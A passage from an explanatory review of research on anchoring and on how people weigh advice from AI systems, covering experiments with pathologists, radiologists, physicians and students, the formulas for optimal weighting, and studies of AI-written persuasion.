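Even a partial pull like this can make people switch answers when there are only two options. Someone who is 52% sure that a building holds civilians needs only a slight push to say that it holds enemies, while someone who is 90% sure will probably not change their mind. In the first drone experiment, the people who switched had started out less confident than those who didn't, which anchoring would predict, but so would most other explanations of influence.

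### Two explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they have seen and adjust it too little. In another experiment, they gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, which would make their anchor a partial result they had calculated themselves.

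Adjusting takes effort, and people may stop at the first estimate that seems plausible. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) discusses a theory by Lieder and colleagues that stopping there can be a sensible compromise, because a more accurate estimate may not be worth the extra time.

The other main explanation, selective accessibility, is that the anchor affects which evidence comes to mind. People who consider whether as many as 65% of countries are African may start listing the African countries they know. Those who consider 10% may think about how many countries there are elsewhere. Whatever they thought of is then easier to recall when they make their own estimate. An AI's suggested diagnosis could similarly prompt a doctor to look for signs that fit it.

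More time and effort should help if people adjust too little, but may not help much if the anchor has changed the evidence they have in mind, because they will keep working with lopsided evidence. Paying participants did not reduce the effect, which fits the second explanation, selective accessibility, slightly better, though they may have been trying hard without payment. Both explanations could also be true.

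### Advice that people had been told was useless

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, looked for anchoring in the judge-advisor procedure. Earlier research had suggested that people generally use advice less than its quality warrants, but Schultze and colleagues predicted that people would use poor advice too much because they would anchor on it.

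Their four experiments supported this. The researchers told participants that the advice was useless, so participants' distrust was clearly warranted, but they still systematically moved their numerical estimates towards it. The advisors were not AI systems, so the results concern advice in general.

People might still use such advice on purpose, perhaps because they don't quite believe the researchers or think even bad advice could contain a hint. Schultze and colleagues therefore controlled for how much participants intended to use the advice, and still found that participants moved towards it.

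The jar of sweets illustrates the reasoning behind such a control. Suppose a woman first guesses 100, sees a useless suggestion of 140 and settles on 108. Her WOA is 8/40 = 0.2. If she meant to give the suggestion a weight of 0.05, her intention explains a move of 0.05 × 40 = 2 sweets. Anchoring is an obvious explanation for the other 6.

This reasoning requires a good measure of what people intended. Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment showed that people can be wrong about how advice affected them. People may also be embarrassed to admit that they used advice after a researcher called it useless. If they understate how much they meant to use it, some deliberate use will look like anchoring.

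Chance variation between guesses can look like anchoring too. Suppose the woman would guess 100 on average but first says 120. Her next guess will probably be lower, whatever she sees in between. If the useless advice is a random number around 100, it will probably be below 120 as well, so she will seem to move towards it even if she ignores it. Controlling for her intentions wouldn't remove this effect, but a comparison group that estimated twice without advice would reveal it. The publisher's page for *On the Inability to Ignore Useless Advice* provides four data files and an analysis script, which should help others check how much this variation contributed.

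Schultze and colleagues also found that the part of people's movement toward advice that they attributed to anchoring did not depend on the quality of the advice. If that's right, anchoring harms people's judgments when advice is useless but may help when it is good, because people who would otherwise give a good adviser too little weight would end up closer to the right amount.

### The same number as advice or as an arbitrary anchor

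If people move towards useless advice because of anchoring, all advice might work this way. In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler (2019) tested this by presenting the same information as either advice or an arbitrary anchor. In four experiments, people gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still systematically affected their judgments.

Neither anchoring nor deliberate use of information can explain both results by itself. If advice worked only as an anchor, it shouldn't have mattered whether the researchers called the number advice. The arbitrary numbers should have had no effect if people responded only to numbers they considered informative.

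Participants' confidence was related to how much they took the number into account when it was advice, but not when it was an arbitrary anchor. Hütter and Fiedler take this as a sign that people did not consider the anchors informative. This makes it less likely that participants treated the anchors as hints from the researchers.

The effect of an arbitrary number may not show how much of the influence of advice is due to anchoring, because anchoring may be stronger when the number is advice. People may think harder about a number they take seriously, which could bring more evidence for it to mind. Suppose people gave a number a weight of 0.1 when it was arbitrary and 0.3 when it was advice. Anchoring would account for a third of the advice's influence only if the anchoring effect were the same size in both cases.

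Whether the advice supposedly came from a human or a computer made no difference in these experiments. It did matter whether the advice was about the item participants were judging. Selective accessibility could explain this, because a number about that item would prompt more thoughts about it. But people also have good reason to pay more attention to advice that answers the question.

### Pathologists and an AI's estimates

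Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked for anchoring among 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated it again for the same images, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

The AI's estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest. Participants' average error was lower with the AI than without it, falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they did.

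Rosbach and colleagues report an average reliance of 0.51, which seems to mean that people moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate. But they used a modified version of WOA:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This equals ordinary WOA if the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. Outside that range, it can be high even for someone who ignores the advice, as truncated WOA can. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, and the AI later suggests 45%. She ignores it, but her estimates vary by 10 points from one session to the next. If her second estimate is 50%, her reliance is 10/(5 + 10) = 0.67. If it is 30%, her reliance is 10/(15 + 10) = 0.40. The average is 0.53, slightly above the figure in the experiment.

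The researchers also used a regression, which estimates how well the final answers can be predicted from the first answers and the AI's:

| Cases | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the first estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 |

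Rosbach and colleagues conclude that participants anchored on the AI's estimates, even when these were worse than their own, and did so more strongly under the time pressure of a countdown. The average reliance score also rose, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

Unlike the reliance score, the regression accounts for the direction in which people moved. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, so the study has the same problem as Peters and Scharlau's experiment. Even if a pathologist ignores the AI, her second estimate will tend to be close to the AI's because both are attempts at the same true percentage. If the true percentage varies widely between images, and her errors in the two rounds are unrelated to each other and about as large as the AI's, the regression will give her first estimate and the AI's weights of nearly 0.5 each.

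Real pathologists probably repeat some of their errors, for instance by always overestimating a certain type of tissue. That would make their first estimates a better guide to their second ones, so the AI probably did influence them, but its effect was likely smaller than 0.44.

The countdown could have changed the weights in a similar way. Participants' first estimates were less accurate when they were rushed, and so worse predictors of their later ones. The regression may therefore give more weight to the AI even if people rely on it no more than before. If they do rely on it more, they may have a good reason, because someone with ten seconds to look at an image learns less from it and the AI's estimate becomes more useful to them.

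Splitting the cases by whether the AI was closer to the truth creates another distortion. The AI is more likely to be closer when the pathologist's first estimate was unusually bad, and people tend to improve on unusually bad estimates when they try again. That improvement would make the AI look more influential in the cases where it was closer.

Some of the mistakes were potentially serious. The researchers checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for a type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (about 7%), the participant moved from the correct side to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 others, the participant moved with the AI from the wrong side to the correct one. By this threshold alone, following the AI caused slightly more errors than it corrected, although it seems to have reduced the average error.

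Even if participants gave the AI nearly half the weight, this wouldn't show that they were biased. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that moving halfway towards well-intentioned, independent advice is generally rational, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way. The participants also couldn't be sure which estimates were wrong. The researchers measured participants' confidence and experience but not their trust in the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone followed it despite distrusting it.

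### Predictions that participants thought were 85% accurate

Rastogi and colleagues studied anchoring in yes-or-no predictions. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class, using information such as each student's number of absences and previously failed classes. Participants practised on 15 students, with feedback, and then made 36 predictions while seeing an AI's prediction.

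The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose the practice cases to match. Its accuracy on new cases was about 67%. The researchers also reversed eight of its correct predictions, so only 58% of the predictions that participants saw in the main task were right.

Participants had between 10 and 25 seconds for each student. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that people anchored on the AI's prediction and needed time to adjust away from it. But people with more time can also study the student's information more carefully, which gives them better grounds to disagree.

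To justify using agreement with the AI as a measure of anchoring, the researchers describe a model in which people multiply the odds from different sources of evidence:

final odds = (odds from student data)^α × (odds from AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

If all three exponents are 1, the person follows Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs. Anchoring means β is greater than 1, so the AI's prediction counts for more than it should. The higher β is, the more often people agree with the AI.

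People will also agree more often if they think the AI is more accurate, even if β stays at 1. Suppose a participant is 75% sure that a student will fail (3 to 1), counting both the data and the prior odds. The AI predicts a pass. Someone who believes the AI is 85% accurate should treat this as odds of 0.85/0.15, or 5.7 to 1, in favour of a pass. The final odds are 5.7/3 = 1.9 to 1 in favour of a pass, so following the AI is reasonable. If the participant knew only 58% of the predictions were right, the odds from the AI would be 1.4 to 1, and rejecting the prediction would be reasonable.

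Collins (2025) makes this objection, without the calculation, in a blog post called *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* He argues that participants had good reason to believe the AI was 85% accurate, since the researchers said so and the practice cases confirmed it. He is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information that was meant to deceive them. He also points out that researchers can't tell from disagreement whether people started from the AI's answer and adjusted, or deferred to it unless they saw a clear reason not to.

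The reversed predictions strengthen his case. The researchers chose cases in which the AI had originally given the correct answer a probability of 60% to 80%. A participant who read the data as well as the AI did would have been at most 80% sure (4 to 1) that the reversed prediction was wrong. Participants believed the AI was 85% accurate, which put the odds that its prediction was right at 5.7 to 1, so 4 to 1 was not enough to reject it. By this calculation, a reasonable person would have followed all eight reversed predictions, but participants rejected about half to two-thirds of them.

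Like the researchers' model, the calculation treats the student data and the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although the AI used the same kind of data. Some participants may have noticed that a prediction clearly didn't fit the data and concluded that the AI had gone wrong. Still, it is hard to argue that people gave the AI too much weight if they rejected its predictions more often than they should have under the model.

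The second experiment gives better evidence of influence, because one group made predictions without the AI. The 479 participants saw three pieces of information that the AI lacked, so they had a chance to correct its mistakes. The researchers again told them it was 85% accurate, but its real accuracy was 60%.

| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
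| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time varied at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and told how confident it was | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI's wrong predictions clearly misled people. In low-confidence cases, the fourth group had the same 25 seconds as participants without the AI, but they were right 24 percentage points less often when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also did better when the AI was right. Collins notes that people could avoid being misled only by ignoring the AI completely, which nobody who thought it was 85% accurate would do.

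Extra time alone made little difference in this experiment. People given 25 seconds for the low-confidence cases did only about a percentage point better than people given an average of 17.5 seconds. They did noticeably better when they were also told that the AI's confidence was low. This is easier to explain if people were weighing the AI's prediction by how reliable they thought it was than if their main problem was too little time to adjust. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of telling people about the AI's confidence from the effect of extra time, since no group got that information without the extra time.

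Collins goes further and argues that people usually rely on AI too little. He reanalysed data from Dietvorst and colleagues' follow-up on algorithm aversion and found that people who could change a model's forecasts by up to ten points did no better than the model alone, and that another group's changes made the forecasts worse. This is a good reason not to treat all reliance as bias. But the models in question were better than the people using them, and people could underuse good advice and still be drawn towards useless advice.

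### How to tell anchoring from reasonable updating

Anchoring and reasonable updating both make people move towards advice. The clearest way to tell them apart is to randomly assign people numbers that they know are uninformative. If people who see higher numbers give higher estimates, reasonable updating can't be the explanation. Researchers would also have to check that people believed the numbers were uninformative, since someone who suspects a number contains a hint has a reason to use it.

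The wheel of fortune meets this standard fairly well. Collins mentions that the wheel was rigged to stop at 10 or 65, but participants could assume it was random. Hütter and Fiedler's arbitrary anchors also come close, and the confidence results suggest that people did not think the anchors were informative. Schultze and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for advice, if their measure of intention captured most of the deliberate use of that advice.

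Neither AI experiment meets the standard. The pathologists had good reason to think the AI's estimates were informative, and the people predicting students' results had been told the AI was much more accurate than it was. Both groups may also have been anchored, but their behaviour can be explained without anchoring.

When advice is informative, researchers can use people's estimates of their own accuracy and the machine's to calculate how much weight the advice should get, then check whether people give it more. A simpler option would be to extend the pathology experiment by having some participants repeat the task without the AI and others repeat it with percentages they had watched a computer draw at random. The difference between the two groups would show how much a meaningless number affects answers.

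## Why a doubtful machine can deserve some weight

People may also follow a machine they distrust on purpose, because poor advice can still contain information. A forecaster who is right about rain 60% of the time isn't very good, but can still help someone who has no idea whether it will rain. How much weight such advice deserves depends on how good the person's own judgment is and whether the person and the machine tend to make the same mistakes.

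### When two answers disagree

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset. A woman studies it and is 55% sure of her answer. She thinks a program gets only 60% of such questions right, and that its mistakes are unrelated to hers. The program then gives the other answer.

Either she is right and the program is wrong, which had a probability of 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22, or she is wrong and the program is right, which had a probability of 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27. The disagreement rules out everything else, so the probability that her answer is right is now

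0.22 / (0.22 + 0.27) = 0.45

She should switch, even though she has a low opinion of the program. If she is *p* sure of her answer and the program's accuracy is *m*, the general formula is

probability that her answer is right = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*m*]

This is below one half whenever *m* is greater than *p*, so she should switch if she thinks the program is more likely to be right than she is. The table shows how sure she should be of her own answer after the program disagrees:

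| Program's accuracy | If she was 55% sure | If she was 72% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 23% | 39% |
| 60% | 45% | 63% |
| 50% | 55% | 72% |
| 40% | 65% | 79% |

If she was 72% sure and the program with 60% accuracy disagrees, she should keep her answer but lower her confidence to 63%. The advice deserves some weight even though her decision stays the same. A program with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss and deserves no weight. Advice from a program with accuracy below 50% is evidence for the opposite answer. If a program with 40% accuracy contradicts her, she should become more confident, and if it agrees with her when she is only 55% sure, she should switch to the other answer.

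On a question with more than two options, a program can be wrong most of the time and still be worth following. Suppose a person choosing among five options is 30% sure of her answer and thinks the other four are equally likely. A program that is right 40% of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly, recommends a different option. Her answer now has a 23% chance of being right, and the program's has 36%.

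The students who switched to GPT-4.5's answer after seeing it fail four times are harder to explain this way, because an adviser with that record looks worse than a coin toss. But the students had probably used chatbots before. If a student began with as much trust in the assistant as they would have after seeing it answer 16 out of 20 questions correctly, four failures would lower its expected accuracy only to 16/24, or 67%. That is still higher than the roughly 60% chance of being right that corresponds to the students' average confidence in their own first answers, so switching could have been reasonable for such a student. However, the students said afterwards that the assistant made a lot of errors, which suggests that many of them no longer trusted it that much.

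### The best weight for a numerical estimate

For numerical estimates, the question is how far to move towards the advice. If people give the machine a weight of *w*, the final estimate is

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × machine's estimate

Let σh be the person's typical error and σm the machine's (strictly, the square root of the average squared error). If neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the average squared error of the final estimate is

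(1 − *w*)²σh² + *w*²σm²

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

*w* = σh² / (σh² + σm²)

This is the weight of advice (WOA) that the machine deserves. Say a person's typical error is 10 and the machine's is 20. The best weight is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, and the typical error of the final estimate changes with the weight as follows:

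| Weight on the machine | Typical error of the final estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 20.0 |

A machine whose typical error is twice the person's can still improve the person's estimates, because their errors sometimes go in opposite directions and partly cancel out. But in this case, giving both estimates equal weight is worse than ignoring the machine. Advice helps as long as people give it less than twice the best weight, so an equal average helps only if the machine's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the person's.

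All this assumes that the user's and the machine's errors are unrelated. If the errors in this example had a correlation of 0.3, the best weight would fall from 0.2 to about 0.1, and with a correlation of 0.5 it would be zero. Using a machine that makes larger versions of its user's own mistakes does not improve the user's estimate. The formula also does not justify moving towards a number one knows to be useless, as people did in the anchoring experiments, because such a number is not an estimate of the right answer.

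The same reasoning applies to advice from other people. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, call it a robust finding that independent, well-meant advice makes estimates more accurate. Their three experiments also suggest a benefit the formula leaves out. When people received advice on one question, such as the distance between two European capitals, their first estimates on later questions improved, especially if the advice was good. Someone who notices that their guesses are always higher than the adviser's can start to guess lower. If the adviser is bad, they could pick up the adviser's errors instead.

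### Trust compared with self-confidence

Lee and Moray used a similar comparison to explain how people operate automated equipment. They studied how operators changed their strategies when a system developed faults, and proposed that the choice between automatic and manual control depends on the operator's trust in the automatic controller and self-confidence in controlling the system by hand. In the account they published in 1994, the important quantity is the difference between the two:

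trust − self-confidence

Operators tend to use the automatic controller if they trust it more than their own skill, and take over if they trust it less. So an operator who distrusts the controller, rating it at 3 out of 10, will tend to leave it on if she rates her own skill at 2, while one who rates the controller at 8 and himself at 9 will tend to switch it off.

This is close to the rule for two-option questions, which is to switch if *m* is greater than *p*. But that rule compares two probabilities of being right about a particular question, whereas questionnaires usually ask about trust and self-confidence in general, on scales that may not match. The comparison also leads to good decisions only if both beliefs are accurate. Someone who is right 72% of the time but believes the figure is 55% will switch to the answer of the program that is right 60% of the time, and will usually be wrong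 to switch.

Recent experiments support the idea that people follow advice less when they are confident in themselves. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from an AI's prediction. Higher confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with lower odds of switching to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). If that ratio is for one point on the scale, a person who switched 60% of the time at one level of confidence would switch about 47% of the time at the next level up. The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so the result wasn't just due to confident people having more right answers to keep. But only 27 people took part, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data.

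*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) studied people who could ask a generative AI for help with written plans. It measured reliance as the similarity between the final plan and the AI's advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effects were small: similarity was 0.03 lower for each extra unit of confidence in one's own planning and 0.02 higher for each extra unit of confidence in the AI. The study detected no interaction between the two kinds of confidence, as one would expect if people subtract one from the other, but this is weak evidence that no interaction exists.

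These are correlations, so something else could explain them. A hard question, for instance, might lower people's confidence and make them think a computer would do better. The same objection applies to the drone simulation, where the people who switched had also started out less confident. The betting experiments on algorithm aversion provide stronger evidence, because the researchers raised some people's self-confidence by giving them an easier target.

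### People who give advice a constant weight

To weigh advice well, people would have to judge how reliable it is each time. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) found that many people do something simpler. In the study, 89 participants looked at displays of blue and orange dots and estimated the proportion of each colour on a slider. They then saw a recommendation, answered again, and saw the correct answer and how far off each estimate had been. Each participant completed 105 trials, a fifth of which had no recommendation.

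The recommendations were always within 1.5 percentage points of the truth in the first phase. In the second phase, they could be wrong by up to 10 points, and in the third they were accurate again.

| | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of first estimate | 3.06 | 2.91 | 2.75 |
| Average error of recommendation | 0.75 | 5.00 | 0.75 |
| Average error of second estimate | 1.58 | 2.75 | 1.79 |
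| Average weight of advice | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Approximate best weight | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.93 |

The last row, which is not in the paper, comes from putting the average errors into the formula for the best weight. This gives only a rough answer because the formula requires squared errors. Still, it suggests that participants gave the accurate recommendations much less weight than they deserved and the poor ones slightly more.

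In the second phase, participants followed a machine they had good reason to distrust, without obvious harm. They had seen from the feedback that its recommendations were worse than their own estimates, but still moved about a third of the way towards them. Their second estimates were slightly more accurate than their first, though some of the improvement could have come from answering twice.

The bad phase seems to have made participants give the machine less weight afterwards. They gave it less weight in the third phase than in the first, although it was just as accurate, and their second estimates were worse even though their first ones had improved. But Love and colleagues did not ask participants how much they trusted the recommendations, or tell them whether these came from a computer. They also truncated WOA, which matters because 26% of the values were below 0 or above 1.

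Love and colleagues use "averaging" to mean moving the same share of the distance towards the advice each time, which need not be half. They compared this with two other strategies. Someone who doubts the machine when its advice is far from their own estimate would move a smaller share of the way towards it, and someone who doubts themselves would move a larger share. Averaging was the most common strategy, fitting best for 63 of the 89 participants in the first phase and 50 in the third, but for only 36 in both.

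Giving the machine a constant weight of 0.32 is quite safe, because it makes people less accurate than they would be alone only if the machine's typical error is more than about 2.3 times theirs. A constant weight of 0.5 does harm once the machine's error is more than about 1.7 times theirs, so a person who splits the difference with every adviser will give a very inaccurate machine too much weight.

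The strategy also works badly with a machine that is usually accurate but occasionally fails completely. If the machine's estimate is 60 points from the truth, a person whose first guess was correct and who gives the machine its usual weight of 0.57 will end up 34 points off. When the recommendations in the experiment suddenly got worse, participants gave the first bad one an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the one before. They could have treated an implausible number as a sign that something had gone wrong, but mostly did not until they saw feedback.

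### Radiologists who gave accurate predictions too little weight

Experts don't necessarily weigh advice any better. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability that patients had certain conditions from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

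By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Its predictions moved participants' estimates about 18% closer to them, but did not make the estimates more accurate on average.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues used data from 68 of the radiologists, who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. They estimated how much weight each source of information received:

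log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would give both terms a weight of 1. Say a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of a condition, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the patient has it. If the two judgments are independent, the probability should rise to 63%. With the estimated weights, it rises only to 40%.

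The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction and their own judgment as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. This can lead people to change their minds in the wrong direction. For example, a radiologist sees something that makes her fairly sure a rare condition is present, and the AI gives a probability of 30%. On its own, 30% is high for a rare condition, so she becomes more confident. But if the AI usually gives a much higher figure for X-rays that look like this to her, 30% should have made her less confident.

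According to the researchers' model, radiologists who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25%, where the model predicted they would move in the right direction but not too far, the error fell by 0.10. In the remaining half, it rose by 0.03. The gains and losses almost exactly cancel, which explains how an accurate AI could influence radiologists without helping them.

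Few of the radiologists seem to have distrusted the AI. In a survey at the end, only 16% called it inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. So most thought fairly well of it but gave it little weight, which is the opposite of following a machine they distrusted. They may have thought the AI was good but that they were better, as Lee and Moray's account would suggest. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists combined the information badly, or combined it sensibly but misjudged how good the AI was. They also cite a later analysis in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more correctly gained more from the AI.

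The weights are averages, and about 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. The researchers did not preregister the model, though several alternative versions fitted the data worse.

### The same accuracy with two labels

The radiologists' judgments don't show whether they would have given more weight to equally good information from a familiar source. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested this with 372 Danish primary care physicians. Each physician read six fictional cases of patients with a possible urinary tract infection and estimated the probability of infection. They then saw a positive or negative result and estimated the probability again. One group's results came from a dipstick test, which the physicians use routinely, and the other group's came from a hypothetical AI tool.

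The researchers told both groups that the result would be positive for 80% of patients with an infection and negative for 60% of those without one. A positive result therefore doubles the odds of an infection, and a negative one divides them by three. Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 7.6 points (41%) less after an AI result.

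Much of the difference came from physicians who ignored the AI. In the AI group, 34.1% changed their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group. When the researchers asked what had influenced them, physicians who wrote that they were sceptical of the tool or couldn't see how it worked were more likely to have ignored it.

Physicians who used the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as to positive dipstick results. But they gave its negative results too little weight, as did the AI group as a whole. A negative result should lower a 50% estimated chance of infection to 25%, but the researchers estimate that physicians in the AI group would lower it only to about 35%. They were also 15 percentage points less likely than the dipstick group to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative result. Huang and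 colleagues think this is because doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good evidence against an infection, but have no such rule for a new AI tool.

Some of the physicians' caution may have been reasonable. They knew the dipstick from experience but had only the researchers' word for the AI's accuracy. The AI also used the patient's medical history, some of which was in the case description, so the physicians may already have counted part of its evidence in their first estimates. An AI result that repeats what a physician already knows deserves less weight than an equally accurate dipstick result.

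Physicians probably weren't making this second allowance, because they ignored a more obvious overlap in the next part of the experiment, where they saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. The researchers told some physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result, so seeing it separately added nothing, and told others that the two results were independent. Both groups changed their estimates by about the same amount. Physicians were also almost twice as likely to prescribe antibiotics when the AI result and a dipstick result it already included were both positive as when they saw only a positive AI result for the same symptoms.

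## Persuasion, social pressure and saved effort

When a machine gives only a recommendation, people have little to go on except how reliable they think it is. But a machine can also present arguments, make disagreement feel awkward, or save people the work of finding an answer. Any of these could influence someone who distrusts it. Most of the experiments, however, tested people who thought fairly well of the machine or didn't know they were dealing with one.

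### Arguments with an AI label

A person can accept an argument from a source they distrust if they can check it themselves. If an unreliable chatbot points out that a proof divides by zero, anyone can check the proof. But many arguments rely on facts that the reader can't easily check, such as the cost of a policy, and then the source's reliability matters.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people resist an argument more if they know AI wrote it. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had generated the message, others that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest learned nothing about its author.

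Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by almost exactly the same amount with the AI label as with no label, and by 1 point less with the AI label than with the human label. That 1-point difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is not very precise. Its 95% confidence interval includes an increase 2.9 points smaller with the AI label, a gap of about 30% of the average effect. Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

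An AI label is also a weak way to create distrust. The label in this experiment described the model as an expert trained in US policy, which may have reassured people. In the journal version, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the result may not hold for labels that describe AI more sceptically. In the earlier version, they say they did not consider how participants felt about AI in general, so the experiment can't show whether the message persuaded those who disliked or distrusted AI.

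Other experiments have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI instead of a human. But people may call an argument weak and still change their minds. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratings of political messages did not reliably match the messages' effects.

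The evidence on conversations is also mixed. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a language model weakened such beliefs, with no significant difference between people who thought it was an AI and people who thought it was human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people who discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, their beliefs weakened more if they thought they were talking to a human.

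Labels have a clearer effect on images. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling an AI-generated image reduced belief in its implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph is good evidence only if it is real, whereas AI authorship doesn't make an argument's reasoning any worse.

### Persuasion after a warning about bias

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested distrust more directly by giving people a reason to distrust the machine before it argued with them. Each of their 2,144 American participants held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and remain truthful.

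Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning also suggested that OpenAI's founder Sam Altman had links to that party and included a photograph of him with one of its politicians.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one. The stronger warning reduced the change by 0.34 points, or 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who were strongly convinced at the start, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the stronger one.

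On average, people who were warned still changed their minds 72% as much as they otherwise would have, but those who distrusted ChatGPT may have changed theirs much less than everyone else. The average would be the same if the warning reduced everyone's change by 28%, or if 28% of people didn't change their minds at all and the rest ignored the warning. Many participants may not have taken the warning very seriously, since the stronger version lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations.

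Some of the change might also have happened without any conversation. The researchers selected people who had just expressed a mistaken belief, and those who answered carelessly might have given a different answer the second time. If this accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, the conversation moved people by 1.0 point, and the warning removed 34% of that effect. No group answered twice without talking to ChatGPT, so we don't know how much of the change to subtract.

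In the transcripts, people who had seen the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they were dismissing ChatGPT or losing interest. The warning that it might be biased seems to have led them to debate with it, and many of them still changed their minds.

### Why the arguments work

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. So their experiments can't show whether AI persuades people who distrust it, but they help explain why its arguments are effective.

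Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, who had spent about eight hours preparing and could win cash prizes, raised agreement by 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something unrelated did. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

This advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims predicted persuasion closely (R² = 0.89). The limits also changed the length and speed of the messages, so they don't isolate the effect of the claims, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

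Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People who can't tell true claims from false ones can still protect themselves by doubting a source they consider unreliable, but these participants were less able to do this because they didn't know what the source was.

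### An assistant that disagreed with the experts

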